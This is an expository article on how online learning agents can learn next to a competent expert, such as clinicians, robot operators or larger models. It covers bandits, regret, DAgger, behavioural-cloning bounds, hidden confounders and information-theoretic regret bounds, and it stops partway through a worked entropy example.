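# Learning beside an expert: how online learning agents should use human operators, existing controllers and larger models

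## Learning next to a party that is already competent

In machine learning, a system learns beside an expert when it improves from its own experience while someone or something close by can already do the same task well. The expert may be a person, a tuned controller, a previously trained policy or a larger model. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) name three settings where this happens: clinical decision support, robotics, and small AI agents that run next to a powerful large model.

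Many adults with type 1 diabetes inject insulin several times a day but see their clinicians too rarely for timely dose changes. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, tested an app that re-estimates each patient's doses weekly from their glucose readings, meals and injections, along with what it learned in earlier weeks. If a dose setting moves more than 30% from its starting or last approved value, a member of the clinical team must approve the change before it reaches the patient. The algorithm made 504 recommendations for 42 patients over twelve weeks. Clinicians reviewed 50 large changes and approved them all unaltered, and patients overrode 41 recommendations. HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over recent months, fell by 0.40 percentage points more than in a control group whose app did not adapt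 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). Physicians supervised the system more closely in the hospital trial that Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They checked each day's recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760.

In robotics, the expert is often a person who can take control of the robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory module into its slot on a computer motherboard. A person watches and can take over with a 3D mouse whenever the arm gets stuck or is about to make a mistake. During a takeover, the person's motions replace the robot's, and the system stores them for training. Takeovers are long and frequent at first and gradually stop as the arm improves. After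 an hour and a half of training, the arm succeeded in all 100 test trials.

The third case involves no human. In *Sibyl*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's device, to do household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At each step, the small model either acts by itself or calls a large cloud model, Qwen3.7-Max, to choose that one action. The small model completed 95.2% of the tasks with an average of 0.8 calls per task, while the large model completed 82.4% on its own.

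Four terms apply to all these cases. The learner is the system that improves from its own experience while in use. The expert is the already competent, though not necessarily perfect, human or machine beside it, which the literature also calls a mentor, advisor, supervisor or oracle. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Online learning is learning while acting, so mistakes made along the way have consequences. The insulin app fits this definition most strictly, since patients inject the doses it is still learning to set. The robot arm also fits, because each failed insertion takes up time on real hardware. The term applies more loosely to Fang and colleagues' model, which learned in simulation, where a failed task uses only computation and incurs fees for cloud calls.

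### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

The simplest mathematical version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one action from the same fixed set, without knowing the actions' payoffs in advance. It sees the reward for the action it picked but learns nothing directly about the others. Choosing between two drugs for a long line of similar patients is roughly a bandit problem.

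The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost over time compared with always taking the best action:

Reg(T) = Σ (reward from the best action in round t − reward received in round t), summed over t = 1, …, T

An online learner's regret curve should flatten over time. Suppose action A earns one point with probability 0.7 and action B earns one point with probability 0.5. Each choice of B then loses 0.2 points on average compared with A. A learner that picks B 30 times during the first 100 rounds and never again has an expected regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6 points, however long it runs. A learner that keeps choosing at random loses 0.1 points a round on average, or 10 points after 100 rounds and 100 after 1,000.

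Regret is measured against the best action, not against the expert, so an expert who picks A nine times in ten also has regret, at 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 points a round. A learner that copies this expert loses only 2 points in the first 100 rounds, while the learner that explored alone loses 6. By round 300 the two have lost the same amount, and from then on the copier falls further behind with every round. This example shows much of the difficulty of learning beside an expert, since imitation reduces early losses but leads to larger total losses in the long run if the expert is imperfect.

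How should a learner explore when nobody helps it? Thompson sampling is a standard answer, and a good deal of the theory starts from it. The learner chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given current beliefs:

P(choose a in round t) = P(a is the best action | everything observed before round t)

The learner draws one hypothesis about the payoffs at random from its current beliefs, acts as though it were true, observes the result and updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose the learner knows that the payoff probabilities of the two actions above are 0.7 and 0.5 but not which belongs to which action, and starts at even odds. If it tries A and A yields a payoff, the probability that A is the better action rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.58, and the learner picks A in the next round with that probability. If A yields no payoff, the probability falls to 0.3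 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. Exploration decreases automatically as evidence accumulates.

### When a choice changes the situation

In a bandit problem, a bad choice reduces the reward for that round but does not affect the next one. When a robot arm pushes too hard, however, it tilts the memory module in its gripper, and every later motion starts from the tilted position. The standard model for problems where actions have lasting effects is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. In the system of Luo, Xu and colleagues, the state is a set of camera images and readings of the arm's own position and forces, the action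 is a desired motion, and the reward is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.

The learner seeks a policy that maximises the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting favours speed as well as success, even when the only reward comes at the end. With γ = 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps only 0.37. Training a policy to copy a slow demonstrator does not reward speed in this way. Across the robot tasks that Luo, Xu and colleagues timed, their trained policies took 5.4 seconds on average and the imitation policies took 9.6.

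Because a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, many reinforcement learners include a critic, usually a neural network, that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). After each step, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′ and the action a′ that the policy would take there. Over many updates, the value of a final success spreads back to the steps that led to it. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. With the algorithms common in this field, the critic can train on anyone's actions, including the expert's, so a designer can either train the policy to imitate a human correction or have the critic estimate the correction's value from the rewards that followed, as it does for any other action.

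### How this differs from imitation and from solitary trial and error

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two older approaches by their training signal. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, while imitation learning uses the discrepancy between what the learner did and what an expert demonstrated. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. Its well-known weakness is that small errors carry the learner into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors and has no expert to correct it. Cloning also gives the learner no way to notice a better action than the recorded one.

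A learner beside an expert has both signals live. It collects its own rewards, and the expert is still present when things go wrong. On the memory-module task, reinforcement learning without any human data succeeded in 0% of test trials, and cloning 200 demonstrations succeeded in 12%. Reinforcement learning that started from 200 demonstrations but received no live corrections reached 48%. Imitating live corrections without using the reward reached 29%. Combining a few dozen demonstrations, live corrections and reward reached 100%. These results come from one laboratory, and live correction is not always necessary. In a task where the arm flips an object in a pan, 200 demonstrations and the robot's own practice were enough to reach 100%.

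Small language models also learn poorly without an expert. Fang and colleagues trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld using only reinforcement learning, and it completed 9.1% of the tasks with one existing method and 37.4% with another.

### Two questions about the expert

What a learner can infer from an expert depends on what it observes. In the earlier example, two actions give a reward with probability 0.7 and 0.5, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If it sees a perfect expert choose A, it knows that A is better. It can't learn this from the expert's rewards alone, because they average 0.7 whichever action is better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyze in general when outcomes without actions are informative, useless or misleading. When an operator takes over from a robot, the takeover is evidence about the robot's preceding motions as well as about better ones.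 An approval may provide very little information. When clinicians approve all 50 of the 50 large dose changes they review, the algorithm gets no example of a dose to avoid.

A learner should also give the expert less weight as it improves, because advice has to be more reliable to beat what the learner can do alone. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with sound advice and 30% with bad advice. If it solves 50% unaided, consulting the expert helps when the advice is sound more than a third of the time. If it solves 80% unaided, the advice has to be sound more than five times in six. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a method for language models that can consult several advisors, uses a similar comparison to decide whether to consult at all, and it also requires more trustworthy advice as the model's unaided ability rises. Fang and colleagues' results on WebShop, a simulated online store, are consistent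 with this, although they compare two learners of different sizes rather than one learner over time. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model handed 64.8% of its steps to the large model and bought the right product in 80.4% of tasks, while a 1.7-billion-parameter version handed over 3.1% and bought the right product in 84.6%.

### Why neither copying nor going alone works in general

A learner that always copies the expert fails most obviously when the expert is fallible. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, then compared their corrections with what the fully trained policy would have done in the same states. A separately trained critic estimated that the policy's actions were at least as valuable as the human ones. Often neither was wrong. People and policy both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts,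 and the researchers attributed the gap between their actions to different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right. A learner that copies every correction may therefore end up mixing two methods that would each have worked alone.

Copying also limits the learner to what its particular expert can do. The small ALFWorld model overtook the large model it consulted, which it could not have done by always deferring. This limit matters less when the expert is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another large model, completed 98.6% of the same tasks alone, so a learner consulting it would have had far less to gain from its own judgment.

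Consulting an expert takes money or time, even when the expert is better in every situation. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired a cheap language model with a stronger one on software repair tasks. The cheap model alone solved 18% of the tasks for $11.48, and the strong model alone solved 62% for $45.90. When a small learned controller chose when to give the cheap model advice, the pair solved 48% for $22.09. Whether the saving over the strong model alone is worth the 14-point drop depends on the cost of a failed repair. The same trade-off applies to using a clinician's or an operator's time.

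Ignoring the expert is generally no better. The robot that started from nothing never inserted the memory module, and where mistakes cannot be undone, learning by trial and error may not be an option. But guidance that helps at first can later hinder. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReF-HIL* that a permanent penalty for departing from human actions speeds up early training but later holds the policy back from better actions. They therefore apply the penalty only outside a learned neighbourhood of the human actions. On five real robot tasks, their policies reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes of active training.

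However, the expert's weight should not always shrink towards zero. A learner can make up for lack of skill with practice, but not for facts it never observes. Patients in the insulin trial who overrode a calculated mealtime dose could give a reason, such as exercise, illness or alcohol. The app stored the reason as a note but did not use it to calculate doses.

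## What an expert's behaviour reveals and what it leaves out

A learner can receive expert knowledge in at least six forms, and each leaves something out. The table describes them using the example of a clinician who chooses between two drugs.

| Form | What the learner can infer | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes without actions (the patient recovered) | Which beliefs about the drugs fit the results of good treatment | Very little, if the clinic records results anyway | Which drug produced the result |
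| Actions without reasons (the prescription) | What the expert does in the situations the expert meets | Time to record | Why the expert chose it, how well the other drug works, how to recover from mistakes the expert never makes |
| Corrections (the expert changes the learner's prescription) | That the expert found the learner's choice unacceptable, and a preferred one | Constant attention | Whether an uncorrected choice was good, tolerable or overlooked |
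| A policy that answers queries in any situation | The expert's choice in situations that the learner itself reaches | One answer per query, for as long as training lasts | The facts behind the answer |
| Verbal advice | Reasons and general rules, even for cases that have not come up | Time to explain, and effort to turn words into actions | Whether the advice fits the present case |
| A fallback (the clinic's standard treatment) | A level of performance to which the learner can return | Lost practice, because the learner tests nothing while the fallback acts | Whether a better treatment exists |

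An expert's outcomes can be enough to show which action is best, even if the learner never sees the expert's actions. Suppose that either drug A cures 80% of patients and drug B 50%, or A cures 40% and B 60%. A clinician who always picks the better drug cures 80% of patients in the first case and 60% in the second. A learner that sees only the clinician's cure rate can therefore work out which case holds and which drug to use. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe this as inferring what the world must be like for the expert's policy to be optimal.

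### Why copying lets errors grow

Prescriptions and other action labels answer the more direct question of what to do, but only for the situations in the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse what happens when a policy trained on such recordings goes to work. Let ε be the rate at which it disagrees with the expert in situations the expert meets, T the number of steps in the task, and J the total cost of a policy, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

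J(copying policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps afterwards on which to add to the loss. Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers from it, so that this step and every later one add one unit of loss. The expected loss is about 4.9 units over 100 steps and 18.8 units over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Some tasks do behave this way, so the bound is tight.

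The same paper introduces DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects labels in the situations the learner itself reaches. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then performs the task, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it visited. The learner trains again on these answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The designer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not waste labels on situations that a better one would never reach. In practice, handing control to the learner from the second round onwards often worked best.

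For DAgger, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the disagreement rate that the best available policy achieves across the situations visited during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The proof compares policies that use the learner for some number of steps and then switch to the expert. Making the switch one step later adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step, and T such changes turn the expert's policy into the learner's. If u is three units and the disagreement rate is again 0.1%, the bound on the extra cost is 0.3 units over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200, plus the constant.

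This linear growth depends on several assumptions:

- The expert can answer in every situation the learner reaches, including ones that a competent person would never get into.
- Mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.
- Some policy that the learner can represent agrees closely with the expert in all the collected situations. The learner's observations must therefore contain what the expert relies on.
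- The training loss is bounded and strongly convex (it curves upwards, with a single minimum), and it counts each disagreement at full weight or more.
- Training runs long enough. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, with unlimited data in each round, or to u²T² with a fixed number of runs per round.

The first assumption is demanding because DAgger needs what Santana describes as continual access to the expert. It can also make the expert's task harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the robot's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give good corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and hand back control, which is easier but yields labels only where the expert sees danger. Other systems let a person nudge the robot through a force-feedback device without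 interrupting it, but the person then has to match the robot's motion.

### When recordings are enough

DAgger's advantage is smaller than the two bounds suggest. The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many recordings a learner needs. They studied behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's recorded action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. The shortfall in total reward is then at most of the order of

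R × log(number of candidate policies) / (number of recordings)

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. If a run earns one point for success and nothing otherwise, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out. If every step can earn a point, the shortfall grows linearly with length, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable.

The length of the task need not matter. For example, a candidate policy that departs from the expert somewhere in 10% of runs has only about a 4% chance of agreeing with all of the first 30 recordings, however long the runs are, so training soon rules it out. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert cannot improve on this result without further assumptions about the policies. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the cloned policy's regret relative to the expert.

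Robots often fall outside these conditions, because a learner can reproduce a chess move exactly but can only approximate a motor command. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps disturbances. The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. The recordings may fit two different physical systems equally well, and actions that imitate the expert in one can destabilise the other. If the system is itself unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone avoids the problem in the worst case.

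*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies. Simple cloning works again if the expert's recorded runs cover a wide enough range of situations. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, a technique called action chunking, also did better in simulation.

Another reason to ask an expert for labels is that the expert sometimes slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who acts well except on a random fraction η of steps, and a learner that aims to match the expert's performance without the slips. Even if the learner knows how the noise works, the number of recordings it needs includes the factor (1 − η)^(−(T + 2)), where T is the number of steps in the task. With slips on 10% of steps, this factor is about 240 for a task of 50 steps and 46,000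 for one of 100. A slip during a recorded run changes everything that follows, but a slip in answering a query spoils only one label. If the learner can query the same expert about situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds therefore grows only with the square of the task's length.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on the addition of 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the expert's steps corrupted, and on school mathematics problems with a deliberately erratic teacher model. In both tests, training on the learner's own attempts clearly beat copying. With a clean expert, the two approaches performed similarly. Expert errors, continuous actions and a policy that the learner cannot represent exactly are therefore better reasons to query the expert than the length of the task.

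### Facts that only the expert can see

More labels do not help if the expert acts on a fact that the learner cannot observe. Suppose half of all patients carry a marker that only the clinician can see. Patients with the marker need drug A and the others need drug B. The right drug works in 90% of cases and the wrong one in 30%. The clinician gives each drug to half of the patients and succeeds 90% of the time. All patients look alike to the learner, so it can only copy how often the clinician uses each drug. Half of its patients get the right drug by chance, and it succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of cases.

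No policy without access to the marker does better, since giving everyone A, giving everyone B, or any mixture of the two works 60% of the time. The learner therefore has 30 fewer successes than the clinician for every 100 patients, however long it runs. DAgger does not change this. The clinician would answer every query correctly, but for patients who look identical to the learner, half of the answers would be A and half B. This violates the assumption that some available policy agrees with the expert.

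The records also give a false picture of the drugs. Each drug worked in 90% of the patients who received it, although it would work in only 60% of patients on average. Causal inference, the study of how to separate causes from correlations, writes the difference as

P(success | A) = 0.9, but P(success | do(A)) = 0.6

where do(A) means giving A regardless of the marker. The marker is a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice of treatment and the result. Trials of its own would correct the learner's estimate, but adding them to the records would hide much of the correction. With 500 records of drug A and 100 trials of its own, the learner would see an average success rate of 85%.

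Confounding can even make a useless treatment look effective. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives an example in which rich patients always take a treatment because they can afford it, poor patients take it only when it is prescribed, and the rich patients are healthier whether or not they are treated.

### What confounded records can still teach

A hospital might start testing for the marker after years of prescribing without recording it. The old records might then become useful to a learner that can see the marker from now on. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert was optimal and saw the hidden factor, that the records omit this factor, and that the learner observes it when acting.

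Their first theorem covers a learner that receives no rewards and meets the same mix of cases as the expert did. From the expert's records, the learner can rule out only the policies that would produce different frequencies of situations and actions. In the marker example, giving drug A to patients with the marker and B to the rest would use each drug half the time, and so would the reverse. The first policy succeeds in 90% of cases and the second in 30%. The learner cannot tell from the prescriptions which policy the clinician followed, and picking one at random gives a 60% success rate on average.

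Unequal frequencies would help only if the learner knows that the mix of patients has not changed. If 70% of patients carry the marker and 70% of prescriptions were for A, the clinician evidently prescribed A to carriers. But if the share of carriers may have been 30% when the clinician wrote the prescriptions, A could equally well have gone to non-carriers. More generally, the second theorem shows that when the hidden factor does not affect how situations develop and has at least as many values as there are actions, different expert policies can produce the same records, and imitating the wrong one can give the worst possible result. By the third theorem, any policy that matches the records is optimal if the hidden factor does not affect the reward and the records include every kind of case the learner will meet.

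For a learner that does receive rewards, Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm that reweights the recorded runs to resemble the learner's own behaviour as closely as possible, then adjusts the reward to encourage the learner to stay near them. Their fourth theorem proves that this converges to an optimal policy even if the mix of cases has changed in an unknown way. It does not prove that the recorded runs make learning faster, but the experiments suggest that they can. In simulations of robots that feed, dress, bathe and give drinks to disabled people, using expert runs led to better policies than reinforcement learning alone, with or without the reweighting. In a simulated recommender system, imitation without rewards got the best score when the mix of users stayed the same and a catastrophic one when the researchers reversed the mix, even though the imitator's own training measure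 indicated success.

### Turning demonstrations into a prior

A learner can benefit from demonstrations without observing the hidden factor if it deals with the same case many times. Suppose there are ten drugs, and the records show that clinicians prescribed only A and B, equally often. The records don't show which of the two is right for a particular patient, but they give a learner that treats that patient for years good reason to ignore the other eight. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method called Experts-as-Priors, or ExPerior, in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024).

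The method needs the experts' actions but not their rewards. It assumes that experts who know the hidden factor c choose better actions more often:

P(action a in situation s, given c) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, c))

Q is the future reward of the action, and β measures competence, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. ExPerior then looks for a distribution over c that would make the recorded actions, taken together, most probable. Many distributions usually fit, so the designer can either assume a mathematical form in advance or take the least informative distribution compatible with the records, called the maximum-entropy choice. This distribution becomes the learner's prior, its belief before it has any experience of its own, and Thompson sampling starts from that prior.

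For the long-term patient, the learner starts with even odds that A or B is the right drug. By Bayes' rule, one success with A raises the probability that A is right to 0.75, and one failure lowers it to 0.125, so a few treatments will usually reveal what the marker would have shown.

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the method on bandits with ten actions and 1,000 demonstrations. When the experts mostly chose the same few actions, the version that assumes a form for the distribution had an average regret of 0.7, against 0.9 for Thompson sampling with the true distribution. When the experts' choices varied widely, the figures were 24.5 and 21.5. Demonstrations help less in that case because they rule out less. Regret rose to between 460 and 550 when the assumed form was a normal distribution instead of the correct family, while the maximum-entropy version stayed between 12 and 41.

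The experiments also used Deep Sea, a grid in which the learner has to find a distant goal without knowing its column. ExPerior scored higher than its competitors in all four versions, but its lead over a learner without demonstrations shrank as the number of possible goal columns grew. In Frozen Lake, a 5 × 5 grid, the experts could see a dangerous patch of ice that the learner could not. With nine possible positions for the ice and moderately competent experts, ExPerior's maximum-entropy version reached the optimal score of 6.0, while a similar learner without demonstrations scored −23.3. With nearly random experts, ExPerior scored −22.6. None of the experiments involved human experts.

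The setup assumes that the hidden factor stays the same while the learner practises. The researchers explain why with a two-action example in which the factor changes at random every round. Each action is then wrong half the time, so any algorithm that cannot see the factor has regret that grows linearly. The same problem arises when a clinician sees a new patient each time.

### Reading the hidden factor from history

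Even when the hidden factor stays fixed and the learner can observe evidence of it, a learner that copies recordings of the expert can misinterpret that evidence. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show this in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using a bandit problem with five actions, one of which is correct for the whole run. Only the expert knows which action is correct, but the learner receives a noisy signal after each choice indicating whether it was right.

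Suppose the expert picks the correct action 90% of the time and the signal is accurate 70% of the time. The learner tries action 1 at random and the signal is "wrong". A learner trained only on recordings treats its own past choices as the expert's. Because an expert would rarely pick action 1 unless it was correct, this learner puts the probability that action 1 is correct at 0.79, despite the signal. A learner that uses only the signal as evidence, and not its own choice, puts it at 0.10. The first learner keeps repeating action 1 and treats each repetition as further evidence from an expert. In one experiment, such a learner was still succeeding at the chance rate of one in five after 2,000 steps. Engineers have noticed similar behaviour in driving systems that keep braking or steering because they were already doing so.

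Swamy and colleagues prove that training on the learner's own runs removes the fault if the history eventually identifies the hidden factor and the learner can recover from early mistakes. The learner can get this training from an expert who answers queries or from practice in the environment.

When neither is available, a more recent method works from recordings alone under stronger assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from disturbances that nobody sees. In its airline pricing example, experts know about seasonal demand and events that the records omit. The recorded prices also move with fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set their margins. A learner should infer the seasonal demand from the history without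 imitating the effect of the cost fluctuations.

Ordinary cloning doesn't separate the expert's intended action from the disturbance, because the same disturbance affects both recent history and the recorded action. Shao and colleagues assume that the disturbance adds to the intended action and that disturbances k or more steps apart are independent. History from at least k steps back is therefore independent of the current disturbance but still helps to predict the current situation. Their algorithm first learns to predict recent history and the recorded action from this older history, then trains a policy on the predictions. It outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. The designer must know k or an upper bound on it, and the older history becomes less informative as k grows. The resulting policy gives the best estimate of the expert's action given the history, so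 it cannot account for a marker that leaves no trace there.

### More practice, another measurement or the expert's decision

More practice is the right remedy when the hidden factor persists and the learner's own results depend on it, as with the long-term patient. Practice also corrects false beliefs about how well each drug works on average, but for a stream of new patients it does nothing more. If the learner's success rate with each drug has settled at 60% while the clinician still achieves 90% on comparable patients, the learner probably lacks a fact it needs. The patients must be comparable because a clinician who treats healthier people will also get better results.

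Another measurement helps when someone can observe the missing fact at a reasonable cost. If a test identifies the marker correctly with probability q, a learner that follows the test succeeds in

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

of cases. A test that is right 80% of the time raises success from 60% to 78%, so the hospital has to decide whether 18 extra successes are worth 100 tests. When the expert is a machine, the missing measurement may already exist. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that a program's interface defines its inputs, so a learner with access to the program is unlikely to be ignorant of what drives its decisions. A controller that reads a pressure sensor creates hidden information only if the learner has no access to the sensor.

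If no test exists, the clinician's choice serves as a measurement of the marker. The same formula applies, with q as the probability that the clinician reads the marker correctly. A clinician who reads it correctly 95% of the time achieves 87% success, which is better than the test and far better than a learner that cannot see the marker. The decision should stay with the clinician even if the learner has seen many more patients.

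The learner might also use the clinician's intended choice without always following it. Suppose a clinician recognises the marker but gives B to patients who need A and A to those who need B. This clinician succeeds 30% of the time and a blind learner 60%. A learner that sees the intended prescription and gives the other drug succeeds 90% of the time. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) generalise this idea into a criterion by which an agent chooses its action in light of what it, or the person it assists, was about to do. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) proves that the best policy of this kind never does worse than the best policy that ignores the intention. Without the intention, more data may not help. According to *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022), a learner that relies only on its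 own experiments has no guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than linearly in such environments.

Discovering that the clinician's rule is backwards, however, requires giving patients the drug that the clinician did not intend. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* observes that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical, so the data for this approach may never exist. A safer first step is to show the clinician the 30% success rate.

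## How much an expert's outcomes are worth to the learner

A clinic that publishes its recovery rates but not its prescriptions gives a learner outcomes without actions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues work out the value of such outcomes when the learner can trust the expert completely. In their model, the same action is best in every round, as if one treatment were best for every patient, and the expert knows that action and always takes it. The learner starts with a list of possible worlds and a prior probability for each. Each world specifies how likely every outcome is under every action.

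### Updating on outcomes without actions

A learner can't apply Bayes' rule to an expert's outcome as it does to its own, because it doesn't know which action produced it. It asks instead, for each world, how probable the outcome would be under the action that is best there:

P(world | expert's outcomes) ∝ P(world) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome under the world's best action, and ∝ means the learner rescales the results to add up to 1.

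Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In world 1, treatment A cures 90% of patients and B cures 20%. In world 2, A cures 10% and B still cures 20%. The expert gives A in world 1 and B in world 2, and so cures 90% of patients in world 1 and 20% in world 2. If the expert's first patient recovers, the probability of world 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If the patient does not recover, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11.

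With unlimited outcomes, the learner rules out every world whose best action would produce a different pattern of results from the one it sees. The remaining worlds keep their prior proportions, since nothing in the data separates them. The more the patterns differ, the faster this happens. If world 1 is real, each expert outcome adds an average of 1.65 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds, and about four outcomes bring the odds to 99 to 1. If the expert's cure rate in world 2 were 60% instead of 20%, each outcome would add 0.33 bits, and reaching the same odds would take about 20 outcomes.

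With this update, a bad result can be good news. *Learning from Others' Outcomes* (Wolitzky, 2018) gives an example based on maize farming in Kenya. Crops fail 10% of the time with a full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant, and either 20% or 30% of the time with half a teaspoon. The saving on fertiliser justifies the half dose only if its failure rate is 20%. A neighbour who knows the true rate therefore uses the half dose and loses 20% of crops if that rate is 20%, and uses the full dose and loses 10% if it is 30%. If a farmer initially considers the two rates equally likely, seeing one of the neighbour's crops fail raises the probability that the half dose is the better choice to two-thirds.

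### From less uncertainty to a lower regret bound

To put a value on expert outcomes, Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure how much they reduce the learner's uncertainty about the best action. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(A\*) = −Σ P(a is best) × log₂ P(a is best), summed over all actions a

It is 0 when the learner is certain, 1 bit when two actions are equally likely to be best, and 5.6 bits when 50 are. The mutual information I(A\*; D) is the average amount by which seeing the data D lowers this entropy. Their main theorem concerns a learner that updates on the expert's outcomes first and then uses Thompson sampling:

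E[Reg(T)] ≤ C × √( T × ( H(A\*) − I(A\*; D) ) )

- E[Reg(T)] is the expected regret over T rounds, averaged over the possible worlds, the expert data and chance.
- A\* is the best action, which the learner does not know.
- H(A\*) is the learner's uncertainty about A\* before it sees any data.
- D is the set of expert outcomes, and I(A\*; D) is their mutual information with the best action.
- C is a constant that depends on the problem but not on the expert.

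Most of the proof comes from *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), which defines the information ratio of a round as the square of its expected regret divided by the information it yields about the best action. If rewards span at most one point and information is measured in nats, this ratio never exceeds half the number of actions under Thompson sampling. A round with high expected regret must therefore also yield a lot of information. The information from all the rounds together cannot exceed H(A\*), and total regret would be largest if it arrived evenly, at H(A\*)/T per round. With an information ratio of Γ, expected regret would then be √(Γ × H(A\*)/T) per round and √(Γ × H(A\*) × T) over T rounds, so the constant C is √Γ. When entropy is in bits, C² is at most 0.35 times the number of actions.

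Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply this bound to a learner that has already updated on the expert data. Its remaining uncertainty is H(A\*) − I(A\*; D) on average. The bound contains the square root of the uncertainty, and the average of several square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the bound still holds with the average uncertainty in it.

With two treatments and 100 patients, the bound without expert data is 8.3 lost recoveries. In the example above, one expert outcome provides 0.397 bits of information and lowers the bound to 6.5. Five outcomes provide 0.887 bits and lower it to 2.8. The bound scales with the square root of the remaining uncertainty, so removing 40% of the uncertainty lowers the bound by only 22%, and removing 89% lowers it by 66%.

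### Choosing between the expert's outcome and one's own

In a second version of the problem, the expert and the learner act side by side. Each round, the learner takes an action and receives its reward, but it can update its beliefs on only one observation, either its own action and outcome or the expert's outcome. Because this choice does not affect the reward from that round, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare the two observations only on information, and the learner uses the one with more mutual information with the best action.

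For the two worlds above, the calculation needs the entropy of an event that happens with probability p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

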